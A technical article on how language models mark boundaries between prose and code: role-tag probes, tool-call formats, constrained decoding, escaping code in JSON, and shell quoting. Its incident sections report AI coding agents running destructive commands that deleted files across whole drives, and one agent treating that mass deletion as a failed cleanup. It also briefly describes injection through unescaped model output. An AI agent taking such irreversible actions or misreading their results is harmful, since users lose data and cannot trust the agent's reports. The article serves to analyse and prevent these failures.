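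In ordinary conversations, tags and style go together, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either. Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking web passages unrelated to chat and wrapping each one in all five kinds of tag in turn. Because the text was the same for every tag, a probe could learn to identify the role only from the tags' effect on the hidden states.

They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to "reasoning" for the text that the model had originally written as its reasoning:

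| Tags in the conversation | Probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

With the correct tags, the same probe gave the user's messages a 3% probability of being reasoning and the model's answers 5%, so it wasn't classifying everything as reasoning. With user tags around the whole conversation, it gave the reasoning text only a 2% probability of being a user's message.

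A probe that learned only from tags can respond to style if tags and style move the hidden states in the same direction. The wrong tag did not noticeably lower the score, as it should have if tags and style had contributed equally.

The gardening test used only one conversation, and its parts stayed in order when the tags were removed. The model could have used that order as well as style, since reasoning comes after a question and before an answer. A larger test used 200 real conversations and four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When the researchers put users' messages inside tool tags, the probes still gave them a 76% to 88% probability of being users' messages and less than a 20% probability of being tool output. The tags had some effect, since one model's score for users' messages fell from 99.7% with the correct tags to 87.6% with the wrong ones.

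Ye and colleagues conclude that models don't keep "tagged as reasoning" separate from "sounds like reasoning". Their probes show the two overlap, but a model could also record the actual tag in a direction these probes don't measure. Training a second probe on text whose tags and style disagree would test for that.

Applying this result to the prose/code judgment is an inference, because a role describes where text came from, not whether it is prose or code. A user's message may be entirely Python, while a model's reasoning and answer may both be in English. Role tags also matter only because developers train models to follow them, sometimes with methods designed to separate instructions from data. The `#` that starts a Python comment has a fixed meaning, and models see it in a vast number of files during pretraining. They may have learned to follow it more reliably than role tags, which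 would fit Gurnee and colleagues' finding that many code neurons are inactive inside comments.

Researchers could test this inference with a similar experiment. They could place identical passages in comments, in quoted strings and outside both, then train a probe to tell the three apart from the effect of the delimiters alone. If the probe then classified commented-out code as live code, appearance would be outweighing the label there too.

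## How do models switch between prose and code in their own output?

When a model writes a reply, it has to produce the delimiters between prose and code, whereas a file it reads, such as `accounts.py`, already contains them. Other software uses the delimiters in the reply to separate the parts to display from the parts to run.

Several devices can mark the switch:

| Device | How the code starts | How it ends | What can go wrong |
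|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown fence | Three backticks, often followed by the name of a language | Three more backticks | The code contains three backticks |
| Text tag | An opening tag such as `<code>` | A closing tag | The code contains the closing tag |
| Special tokens | A reserved token and the name of a tool | Another reserved token | The model names a tool that doesn't exist |
| Triggered grammar | A chosen tag or token | The grammar is complete | The trigger comes too early or never |

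Backticks and text tags are made of ordinary characters, so a program can contain them by accident. A special token is an entry in the model's vocabulary that ordinary text doesn't produce unless the software converts typed text into it.

### One reply, from prose to a tool call and back

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes Harmony, the format that two of the company's open-weight models use. Special tokens separate messages. Each message the model writes has a channel: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for calls to a developer's functions, or "final" for the answer to the user. The model can also address a message to a recipient, such as a function.

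In the model card's example, a developer has supplied a weather function and a user asks about San Francisco. The example stops at the function call. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) describes what happens next in a harness that Mavrin built, which is the software that connects a model to its tools.

| Step | What happens | Who sets the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software writes the instructions, a description of the function and the user's question, then opens a message for the model | Software |
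| 2 | The model chooses the analysis channel, notes in English that it needs the function, and ends the message | Model |
| 3 | The model opens a second message, chooses the commentary channel, addresses it to `functions.get_weather` and marks the content as JSON, a common format for structured data | Model |
| 4 | The model writes `{"location":"San Francisco"}` and a token that ends the call | Model |
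| 5 | The harness reads the function's name, parses the JSON, runs the function and adds the result as a new message | Software |
| 6 | The model chooses the final channel and answers in English | Model |

The model sets most of the boundaries, but nothing runs until the harness acts on them. If the model wrote the same JSON in the final channel, the user would see it. Harmony also makes mode inference partly explicit, because in step 3 the model specifies a destination before it writes any content. It can then condition every later token on the fact that a program will read the content.

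In the example, the developer's function is called `get_current_weather`, but the model calls `get_weather`. This may be a mistake in the document rather than a recorded failure, but Mavrin's harness would reject the call because no tool has that name. It also rejects a message with no channel, a reply with both a tool call and a final answer, a reply with neither, and arguments that don't parse. The model then gets another try, up to ten times. Mavrin reports that the model rarely breaks the format when it has familiar tools, but gives no rate.

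Calls to missing tools can be very common. In public logs of gpt-oss-120b fixing software bugs, Mavrin counted 860 calls to `apply_patch`, a file-editing tool that the harness in those tests didn't offer. He attributes this to training, in which the model presumably used that tool constantly. When he supplied the tool, the problem disappeared. The model had correctly marked the text as tool calls, and its only error was calling a tool that wasn't available.

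The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, when it used the tools from its training and its native format. OpenAI had published 60.7%. The larger gpt-oss-120b had scored only 26% on a public leaderboard that uses a generic harness, against a published 62.4%. Mavrin attributes this gap to the harness. That is plausible, but he changed the tools and the format together and did not test the larger model, so the effect of the format alone is unknown.

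The boundaries also affect what the model reads later. OpenAI instructs developers to remove the reasoning from earlier replies in a long conversation. vLLM, a program for running language models, does this with *harmony utils*, which finds the most recent final answer and deletes the analysis messages before it.

### How often models misplace the boundary

Code translation tasks can show how often models add text other than code, because the only useful output is a program. In *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format*, Macedo, Tian and colleagues (2024) gave 11 open-weight models 3,820 translation tasks involving C, C++, Go, Java and Python. In samples of the replies, 40.5% needed some processing before a compiler could use them when the models were given one prompt, and 73.6% did with another. Some replies included explanations, some put the code in a fence, and some had a closing fence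 without an opening one.

The second prompt told the models to respond with code only, yet 59% of the replies contained extra text, compared with 33% for the first prompt, which gave no such instruction. The prompts also differed in format, so the instruction may not have caused the increase. The first prompt ended with a label such as "Python Code:", which code would naturally follow. The second used each model's own chat format, in which models have probably learned to explain their answers.

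Macedo and colleagues then measured how much the extraction of code affects test results. A translation counts as correct if it gives the same output as the original program:

| Prompt and extraction | Replies that compiled | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for code only; whole reply compiled | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| Asks for code only; fenced code extracted | 35.7% | 21.0% |
| Asks for fenced code and opens the fence; fenced code extracted | 52.2% | 31.9% |

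The first and third rows differ by a factor of more than six, although the models were the same. Their ranking also changed. WizardCoder Python 34B scored zero when the researchers compiled whole replies, but came first under the third method, with 43.9%.

In the third method, the prompt opens the code fence and the model only has to close it. This failed for Mixtral 8x7B, which often wrote an introductory sentence and then opened a second fence. The extraction rule took the text between the two opening fences, which was English. None of Mixtral's translations compiled, compared with 54% under the second method.

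All of these models date from 2023, and newer ones may follow formatting instructions better. The study still shows why a low score on a coding test can be misleading unless the testers report how they extracted the code.

### Fences inside fences

A fence can also fail when the model does what the user asked. Suppose a user wants a short setup guide in Markdown, and the model puts the guide in a fence so that the user can copy it. The guide itself contains a fenced command:

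````
```markdown
# Setup
Install the package:
```
pip install accounts
```
Then read the user guide.
```
````

The first and last rows of backticks are supposed to enclose everything else, but Markdown software treats the second row as the end of the block that the first row opened. `pip install accounts` therefore becomes ordinary text. The third row opens a new block, so "Then read the user guide." becomes code. A program that extracted the code blocks would get all of the English but not the command.

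People make the same mistake. Atlassian's *Code suggestions with triple-backticks*, a bug report about the code-hosting service Bitbucket, describes reviewers who propose a change that contains a code fence. The inner backticks end the suggestion early, and the rest ends up in the comment. The report's workaround is to avoid inner fences.

In Markdown, it is usually better to use four backticks for the outer fence. But a model writes from left to right and can't go back to lengthen a fence, so it has to choose the outer fence's length before it writes any of the guide, including the inner fence.

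### Letting a grammar take over

Software can prevent some formatting errors while the model is writing. In constrained decoding, it compares the possible next tokens with a grammar and sets the probability of every forbidden one to zero. It then scales up the rest:

new P(token) = P(token) / total P of all allowed tokens

Suppose a model has written `{"location"` and assigns a probability of 70% to a colon, 10% to a space and 20% to all other tokens combined. JSON allows only a colon or white space at that point. If the decoder enforces this rule by excluding the other tokens, the probability of a colon rises to 87.5%.

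A JSON grammar applied from the start would also forbid any sentence that introduces a tool call. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a method called TagDispatch. The model writes freely until it starts code by writing a tag from a set list, in which each tag names a function. The software detects the completed tag and enforces the grammar for that function's arguments. Once the arguments are complete, the model can write freely again.

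*XGrammar-2* detects many tags at once by storing them in a tree, where tags that start the same way share a branch. It then tracks which beginnings match the latest characters. The grammar enforces only syntax, so a function call with the wrong city would still pass.

The trigger for switching formats should be something the model won't write for another reason. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues let models reason in free text before answering in JSON. In one version, a grammar began constraining the output at the first `{` or at the end of the text. Mathematical working can also contain a `{`, and when it did, the grammar cut the reasoning short. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this lowered accuracy by more than 30% compared with a version that used only the end of the text as the trigger.

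Llama 3 8B answered 77.9% of the GSM8K problems correctly with the end-of-text trigger, 66.2% when the software searched free text for a phrase such as "answer is:", and 48.9% when the JSON grammar applied from the first token. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the reasoning was identical in the end-of-text and free-text versions, so the gap of about 12 points between them depended only on how the software obtained the answer. These results concern the boundary between reasoning and an answer, which is similar to the boundary between prose and code but not the same. The end-of-text trigger also suits only replies with a single structured part at the end, so an agent that calls a tool halfway through needs a different trigger.

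A trigger may also never appear. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) starts its grammar at the marker that closes a model's reasoning. A model that answers without reasoning first never writes that marker, so the grammar never applies. To prevent this, the software restricts the first token to either the marker that opens the reasoning or a valid start to the answer.

*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes "tool suppression", in which models make fewer tool calls when they must produce structured output. A grammar that allows only the final answer could cause this by itself, because it would forbid the tokens that start a tool call.

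### Code inside JSON

Many tools take their arguments as JSON, so a model that sends a program to one has to write the program inside a JSON string. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks*, from the developer of a coding assistant, gives the same two lines of Python in both forms. In a fence, they look as they would in a file:

```python
def main():
    print("goodbye")
```

In JSON, they become `"def main():\n    print(\"goodbye\")\n"`. A quotation mark would end the string and JSON strings can't contain real line breaks, so the model has to write `\"` and `\n` instead. A backslash in the program becomes two. The C statement `printf("Done\n");` needs all of this care, because its own `\n` has to reach the C compiler unchanged:

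| What the model writes in the JSON string | What the parser returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `printf(\"Done\\n\");` | `printf("Done\n");` | Correct |
| `printf("Done\\n");` | An error | The quotation mark before "Done" ends the string |
| `printf(\"Done\n\");` | A statement split over two lines | The JSON is valid, but the C is not |

*Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) records a failure like the one in the second row. An agent was writing a C program that contained `fopen("model.bin", "rb")` and left the quotation marks unescaped, so the parser rejected the command. The repair looks for the quotation mark followed by the next expected field, treats it as the real end of the string, and escapes all the earlier ones. The paper doesn't report whether this raised the agent's success rate. The repair could still fail on a program that contains that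 field's name after a quotation mark.

Models can also escape too much. If a model escapes a line break twice, the parser returns a backslash and an "n" where the line should end, so the whole program stays on one line. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) found that almost no programs with this error worked unless the researchers corrected it.

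Aider tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models from 2023 on 133 Python exercises. All of them did best when they returned the whole file in a fenced code block, and worse when they returned it in a JSON function call. GPT-3.5 wrote worse code in JSON and often broke the format. It would call a function named `python`, which Aider hadn't defined, and put an entire program where the arguments should be. Aider's developer suspected that this came from training for ChatGPT's code interpreter. If so, it was an early case of the habit Mavrin found in gpt-oss.

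Jadhav and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on 164 Python problems, and repaired malformed JSON before they ran the code. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved:

| Model | Free-form reply | Code in JSON | Code in XML tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 75.4 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.6 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 89.1 |

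JSON lowered the GPT-4o models' scores by less than 3 points, and the GPT-4.1 models did about equally well in all three formats. Tags may be easier because they don't require escaping quotation marks and line breaks.

The reasoning model o3-mini solved 60% of the problems with the plain prompt and about 88% with either structured format. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a fixed format helps the model, but it scored at least 77% with every altered prompt, including those that only added a persona or urgency. The plain-prompt result therefore looks like an anomaly, perhaps caused by a failure to extract the code.

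Recent models handle JSON tool calls well, even on hard cases. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, wrote 56 Bash tasks, most of them full of quotation marks, line breaks and other troublesome characters. Six models either returned a bare Bash program or filled in the command field of a shell tool:

| Model | Bare Bash | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.2% | 97.4% |
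| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% | 85.7% |

Only Gemini 3.5 Flash lost more than 4 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 did better with the tool. Everyday commands contain fewer of these characters, so the differences are probably smaller in ordinary use.

JSON still seems to take more tries than code. In *LitXBench* (2026), six models extracted data about experiments from scientific papers, either as JSON or as code. Accuracy was similar, but the models needed 2.0 to 3.6 attempts on average with JSON and 1.5 to 2.6 with code. The paper suggests that developers train models more on writing code than on writing JSON. The JSON held data, not programs, so escaping was probably a minor factor.

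A program can do the escaping instead. When *QuoteBench* placed the models' bare Bash programs into JSON strings without escaping them, success fell by 52 to 66 points. When a standard JSON encoder inserted them, success didn't fall. An agent can therefore avoid the problem by having the model write plain text and leaving the JSON to software. Li and colleagues surveyed six public agent systems and found both designs in use.

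### Whether to write code at all

Before a model marks any boundary between prose and code, it has to choose between answering in prose and writing a program that computes the answer. *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) tested seven ways to influence this choice on 14 tasks and six models. A program could in principle solve all 14 tasks, which included arithmetic, logic puzzles and planning for robots.

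One method gave the model only the question. Three others added an instruction to answer in text, to answer in code, or to reason first and then write code. Two used a prompt to write code when needed, taken from AutoGen, a framework for building agents. The last used OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which lets a model run Python and see the result before it continues. Three of the six models had access to it.

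No method was best on every task for any of the models. These are some of GPT-4o's success rates:

| Task | Text only | Code only | Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying numbers | 38% | 100% | 84% |
| Planning a path | 44% | 71% | 54% |
| Game of 24 | 23% | 5% | 18% |
| Lifting boxes with several robots | 57% | 30% | 50% |
| Reasoning about dates | 88% | 64% | 76% |

With Code Interpreter, GPT-4o multiplied small numbers correctly in text and used code for very large ones. It made most of its mistakes on medium-sized numbers, where it kept using text even though the multiplication was too hard. Smaller models switched to code sooner. GPT-4o mini therefore beat GPT-4o by 100% to 84% on multiplication, and by 62% to 18% on the Game of 24, in which players combine several numbers to make 24.

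Chen and colleagues call this inverse scaling, because performance usually improves with size, and attribute it to the larger model's overconfidence. The explanation fits the pattern, but they didn't measure confidence directly. The effect was also limited to a few tasks, since GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini on 11 of the 14 when both had Code Interpreter.

Code can do worse than prose even on a task that suits code, such as the Game of 24. A good program tries different orders of the numbers and operations until one combination equals 24. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote such a program. GPT-4o mini instead guessed a single expression, wrote a few lines of Python to check it, found that it was wrong and guessed again. The Python was valid, but it only checked guesses, and the model still did the search itself, as it would have in prose. GPT-4o scored 5% when told to use code and 88% with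 AutoGen's prompt added to the question, so the wording of the request strongly affected the kind of program it wrote.

Other tasks need programs that are hard to write. The box-lifting task, for example, combines several constraints, and one of the generated programs ran forever. The stronger o1-preview avoided this problem, scoring 86% on the task with code and 56% with text. Chen and colleagues suggest that, on questions about dates, code limits how a model can reason.

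They also asked each model to rate its confidence in text and in code, then use whichever it rated higher. To compare methods, they divided each score by the best score any method achieved on the same task with the same model. Self-rating averaged 69% on this scale, below the 77% for always using code, although it helped GPT-4o. The best method, at 80%, had the model answer both ways and combine the answers, which takes more time and tokens. Later projects such as CodeSteer train models to make the choice.

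Chen and colleagues also gave the models a second attempt, after running any code and returning its output. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then did better with the three methods that produced mostly code, and worse with three methods that produced mostly text. Running a program gives a model new information that it can't get by rereading its own prose.

Newer models can use that feedback routinely. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to run Python and make tool calls in the middle of their reasoning. At medium effort, tools raised gpt-oss-20b's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, from 72.1% to 90.4%. On difficult science questions, tools raised gpt-oss-120b's score at high effort only from 80.1% to 80.9%. At low effort, tools lowered gpt-oss-20b's rating on competitive programming problems from 1366 to 1251. These figures compare models with and without tools, so they don't show how often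 a model chose wrongly between prose and code.

Writing code also creates new ways to fail, such as producing a program that doesn't run. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025), models wrote programs to answer questions about long JSON responses from other software. Most of the programs ran, especially those by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but code that failed to run accounted for more of the wrong answers as the input grew longer.

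Whether a model calls a tool can depend on details that have little to do with the task. Mavrin found that gpt-oss-20b didn't reliably call its file-browsing tools when their descriptions were in the developer's message, which is where OpenAI's guide puts them. With the descriptions in the system message, the model listed the files in 98.6% of trials where the prompt was to explore a project, compared with 29.4% when it had no descriptions. Even with those descriptions, it opened a file in only 21% of trials where the prompt was to read code.

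## What goes wrong when an agent passes text to an interpreter?

When an agent sends text to an interpreter, three things can go wrong:

1. Prose runs as code. For example, a shell executes a function name that a message only mentions.
2. Code that should run stays prose. For example, a chat program displays a tool call to the user and nothing happens.
3. The boundary ends up in the wrong place. For example, a misread quotation mark turns a command for deleting one folder into one that deletes a whole drive.

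The model, the software around it, or both may be at fault. In some documented cases, each program worked as its designers intended, and the failure came from combining them.

### A function name in a commit message

Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to source code, stores a short message with each saved change, or commit. Suppose an agent has repaired the function `is_idle` in `accounts.py`. It describes the change in Markdown, with backticks around the function's name so that it will appear in a fixed-width font. Then it puts the message in double quotes and sends this line to Bash:

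```
git commit -m "Fix `is_idle` for new accounts"
```

In a shell, backticks mean almost the opposite of what they mean in Markdown. They mark a command substitution, which, as Red Hat's *backtick operator vs parens* explains, runs a command and returns its output to the script. The newer notation for the same thing is `$(...)`. Bash handles the line like this:

1. The opening double quotation mark makes spaces ordinary characters, so the whole message will be one argument.
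2. Double quotes don't switch off command substitution. When Bash reaches the first backtick, it takes everything up to the next one as a command.
3. It tries to run `is_idle`, finds no program of that name and prints an error. The output is empty.
4. It replaces the name with the empty output, which leaves "Fix", two spaces and "for new accounts".
5. It starts Git with that message. The commit succeeds, so the line returns status 0, the number for success.

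An agent that checks only the exit status can miss quoting errors. Li and colleagues found that 23% to 47% of failed runs in QuoteBench, their set of Bash tasks, returned status 0 but left the wrong result.

A gap in the message is the mildest outcome. In *A reminder to use single quotes when writing commit messages*, Eren (2023) tried a message containing `which cp`. That command prints the location of the program `cp`, so the message became "Add /bin/cp thing". If an agent wrote "Explain when to use `make clean`", Bash would run `make clean`, which in many projects deletes the compiled files. A message that mentioned `env` would copy the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords, into the project's history.

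The model is at fault here, because Bash and Git both behaved as documented. The message was good Markdown, but a shell read it before any person did. Eren's remedy is single quotes, which switch off every kind of substitution:

| What follows `-m` | The message Git receives |
|---|---|
| ``"Add `which cp` thing"`` | Add /bin/cp thing |
| ``'Add `which cp` thing'`` | ``Add `which cp` thing`` |
| ``"Add \`which cp\` thing"`` | ``Add `which cp` thing`` |

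Single quotes fail when the message contains an apostrophe, because Bash uses the same character to end the quotation. With one apostrophe, the quotation marks don't pair up, and Bash reports an error without running anything. Two apostrophes are worse:

```
git commit -m 'Don't call `is_idle` if it isn't needed'
```

Bash pairs the four single quotation marks, so it treats "Don" and "t needed" as quoted and everything between them as unquoted. The backticks are in the unquoted part, so Bash again tries to run `is_idle`. Git then receives "Dont" as the message, treats the remaining words as file names and fails. To write an apostrophe safely, the agent has to close the quotation, add `\'` and open a new one, as in `'Don'\''t'`.

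Keeping the message away from the shell is easier. `git commit -F message.txt` reads the message from a file, where backticks and apostrophes have no special meaning to Bash. The agent needs a separate tool to write that file, because using `echo` with double quotes would cause the same error one step earlier. A Bash here-document can also pass several lines of text to a command, up to a chosen end word, but Bash still performs substitutions in that text unless the end word is in quotation marks where the here-document begins.

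Software can also start Git without a shell and hand it a list of arguments. A commit helper with source code on docs.rs, a site for Rust documentation, passes `commit`, `-m` and the message as separate items, so no shell runs the text inside backticks. It also shows the user the message and asks for confirmation. Without a shell, pipes and wildcards don't work. The receiving program can still misread an argument. Many programs treat a file name that starts with a hyphen as an option, and `ssh`, which runs commands on other computers, joins its arguments into one line that a shell on the other computer interprets.

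### Examples and instructions that run

The text an agent reads can also run by accident. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses skills, which are Markdown files that explain how to do a task. brandonwie.dev's *zsh Backtick Evaluation in Claude Code Skills* (2026) describes a skill that produced two errors every time it loaded, one about a missing command called `fixed` and one about a missing command called `3.`. The file included these lines about a change log:

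```
`-` (removed), `!` (fixed)
3. Add entry to `{PATH}/CHANGELOG.md`:
```

The errors may have come from Claude Code's notation for running a command while it loads a skill, which is an exclamation mark followed by the command in backticks. In this file, a backtick follows the exclamation mark, so the software could have taken everything from there to the next backtick as a command. That text is "(fixed)", a line break and "3. Add entry to". A shell would look for a command called `fixed` on the first line and one called `3.` on the second, which matches both errors. This explanation fits better than the author's, which was that Claude Code had passed the file to zsh, the default shell on Macs, and that zsh had treated each pair of backticks as a command substitution. If that were so, the hyphen in backticks should have caused an error as well.

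If this is right, the software treated ordinary Markdown as its own notation. The author's remedy, removing the backticks, works under either explanation, but only for writers who know about the problem. Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, has a similar notation that is less likely to appear by accident. For example, *gemini invoke*, a prompt file from Google's Flutter project, uses `!{echo $TITLE}` to insert a title.

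AutoGen, the agent framework, treats every code block as a request to run it. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._code_executor_agent* defines an agent that searches each message for text between two sets of three backticks and sends every block it finds to an executor. If another agent offers two alternative fixes in one message, the executor receives both. It would also receive a code block that the message quotes as a command to avoid. Rustdoc has the label `no_run` for such cases, but AutoGen treats a label only as the name of a language. The search also ends a block at the next three backticks, even if they are inside the program, as with nested fences.

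This is mainly a fault in the design, because people use code blocks to display code as well as to request its execution. The agent's description for other agents includes the fact that it runs Python and shell blocks, so a model that has read it can avoid putting its own examples in fences. But if the model passes on someone else's fenced example, it has to change the text to keep the agent from running it.

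Microsoft recommends running the code in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files. AG2's *Code Execution*, from an offshoot of AutoGen, explains that code in a container can reach only the resources it is explicitly given. The container limits the damage but doesn't prevent the mistake, and a coding agent usually needs access to the project's files, so those remain at risk.

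AutoGen can also run code directly on the user's machine. Microsoft's *autogen_core.components.code_executor* advises caution with this option, which checks shell commands against a list of dangerous patterns. Such checks match the text of a command, but the shell parses and rewrites that text before running it, so the command that runs can differ from the one that was checked. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) describes this weakness as widespread.

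### Browsers and databases

Shells are one case of a broader problem. The security organisation OWASP defines it in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* as passing a model's output to other software without enough checking or cleaning. The document's examples include web pages, database queries, file paths and email templates.

Suppose a chatbot for beginning programmers writes, "Put your code between `<script>` and `</script>`." If the website inserts this sentence into a page unchanged, the browser can run the word "and" as JavaScript. This causes an error because no variable is named "and", and the user sees "Put your code between ." An attacker can do more harm through cross-site scripting, by getting the model to write a working script that runs in another user's browser with that user's access to the site.

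The usual remedy is to encode the special characters. The website sends `&lt;` in place of `<`, and the browser displays a `<` without treating it as markup. OWASP recommends matching the encoding to the destination, since encoding for a web page doesn't make text safe for a shell or a database. Encoding everything also removes intended formatting, so a site that wants bold text and links in its replies has to decide which markup to allow. As a second defence, OWASP recommends a content security policy, a set of rules the site gives the browser about which scripts may run.

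Databases have a cleaner remedy. Imagine that an agent looks up a customer called O'Brien, and the software pastes the name into a query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

If software inserts the name O'Brien directly into a quoted string in an SQL query, the apostrophe ends the string after "O", and the database rejects the query. An attacker could instead enter a "name" that closes the string and continues with SQL. In a parameterised query, the software sends `SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = ?` and supplies the name separately. The database parses the query before it fills in the name, so no character in the name can change the query's structure.

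However, a parameter can only replace a value. In one of OWASP's scenarios, users describe what they want and the model writes the whole query. One user asks it to delete every table, and the model complies. Parameters can't help because the whole query is code and works as intended. The software needs a different defence, such as a database account that can read records but not delete them.

### Tool calls that don't run

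Software can also fail to run code that the model has marked correctly. On a discussion page for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model, a developer using the name CaryH reported that requests for the weather returned a complete call to `get_weather`, including its special tokens, as visible text. The software never ran the function. A user might work out what had happened, but an automated system could treat the text as the final answer.

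vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* measures how often such failures can happen. The test sent 4,000 requests to Kimi K2. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. When vLLM ran the model, only 218 valid calls came through. The investigation found three faults:

| What went wrong | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM withheld a setting from the template that lays out Kimi's prompts | The prompt lacked the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation in plain text | Kimi's developers declared the setting where vLLM could find it |
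| vLLM converted an empty message into a list | The template expected text, so it printed the list into the conversation, brackets included | The template now handles both |
| The model named a call `search:2` instead of `functions.search:2` | The parser looked for a full stop, found none and discarded the call | Users correct the names of earlier calls, which the model tends to imitate |

The model contributed only to the third fault, usually after a badly formatted history. vLLM had withheld the setting as a security precaution, because the template's code didn't list it by name. Both programs followed their own rules, but together they made the model miss most of its tool calls.

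After the repairs, valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls still failed, now more clearly because of the model, which sometimes called tools from earlier in the conversation that were no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with constrained decoding, which the vLLM setup didn't use.

The choice of software still mattered for a later version of the model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which *K2 Vendor Verifier* (2025) tested on several services in November 2025. All of its tool calls matched the required format on Moonshot's service and on Fireworks, compared with 87% on vLLM. These figures leave out any calls that a service failed to recognise and treated as prose.

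vLLM's investigator proposed making the parser more forgiving, so that it would accept calls with small errors in their names. But a parser that accepts anything resembling a call may also run an example call, such as one given in answer to "What does a Kimi tool call look like?" Correcting the prompt avoids this trade-off, although someone has to check the prompt for each combination of model and software.

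An agent's software can also damage a shell command. *claude-bash-fix*, a script that users can place between Claude Code and Bash, lists reports that the agent's software added a backslash and spaces to `$(...)`, so that Bash no longer recognised the command substitution. It also lists a report that the software inserted `< /dev/null`, which normally gives a program empty input, inside single quotes, where Bash treats it as ordinary text. The script tries to undo these changes before Bash runs the command. This is only a stopgap, because the altered text may not show whether the model intended a backslash or the software added it.

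### A boundary in the wrong place

In July 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor tried to delete one temporary folder on a Windows computer. It put the folder's quoted path inside a longer quoted command, with a backslash before each inner quotation mark. Because of those backslashes, Bash would have treated the inner marks as part of the text. Windows also uses backslashes to separate the folders in a path, and its command interpreter read the line differently.

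The command began deleting from the root of the drive. The bug report *[Windows] Agent Shell* (Aleksey_Nm, 2026) says the computer recorded about 210,000 deletions in 40 seconds. Cursor's staff confirmed that this style of quoting can redirect a deletion to the root.

The model wrote the faulty quotation marks and also misread the result. The command returned an error and the temporary folder still existed, so the agent treated the attempt as a failed cleanup, even though the error messages listed files from across the drive. On Windows, Cursor had no sandbox for terminal commands, a restricted environment that could have confined the damage.

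Aleksey_Nm later added a script that inspects deletion commands before they run. It blocks commands that would delete a whole drive or that contain a path with a backslash just before the closing quotation mark, and it prompts the user about most other deletions. If the script crashes, Cursor runs the command anyway. A dedicated deletion tool that receives the path as a separate argument would avoid the quotation marks, but the path would still need to be checked.

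A boundary can also determine which of two shells fills in a value. These two lines show the difference without deleting anything:

```
sh -c "echo \"$1\"/*" _ cache
sh -c 'echo "$1"/*' _ cache
```

`sh -c` starts a second shell, which runs the quoted text as a program. In that program, `$1` stands for the first input, here the folder name `cache`. On the first line, the outer shell replaces `$1` before the inner shell starts. The outer shell normally has no such input, so it inserts nothing, and the inner shell lists everything at the top of the file system. On the second line, single quotes stop the outer shell from replacing `$1`, so the inner shell replaces it with `cache` and lists the contents of that folder.

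Claude Code made the error on the first line while clearing a cache for the Mythic Society, an Indian heritage organisation, also in July 2026. Its command ran a deletion instead of `echo`. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* (2026), the command deleted files throughout a Linux environment and then on the connected Windows drives. Here the model wrote the text for both shells, so it made the quoting error itself. Single quotes around the inner program would have prevented it.

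A shell replaces an unquoted tilde (`~`) with the path of the user's home folder, but treats a quoted one as an ordinary character that can appear in a file name. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* blames a tilde for an incident in December 2025, in which a user asked Claude Code to clean up an old project and lost their home folder. Docker sells software for isolating agents, so it has an interest in publicising such cases.

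### How much damage an extra shell does

Li and colleagues measured how often correct commands break when passed through an additional shell. They took Bash programs written by eight models and ran each one twice, first by giving it straight to Bash and then by placing the same text between double quotes in `bash -c "..."`. The second method adds another shell, as happens when software sends a command to a remote computer or a container. Any double quotation mark in the program then ends the outer quotation early, and the outer shell performs substitutions too soon.

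They also asked the models for new programs after telling them, in one sentence, that the reply would go between those double quotes. The table gives the percentage of 56 tasks that succeeded:

| Model | Run directly | Same program in double quotes | New program, written for double quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 28.6 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 25.0 | 80.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 30.4 | 89.3 |
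| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4 | 28.6 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6 | 30.4 | 91.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 26.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 |

The extra shell lowered success by 55 to 73 points. The programs didn't change, so the models' ability to write Bash can't explain the fall. Success fell by 29 to 57 points even on the 14 ordinary tasks that Li and colleagues included for comparison, because models often use double quotes in simple commands. Sending the programs through a real `ssh` connection gave almost the same results.

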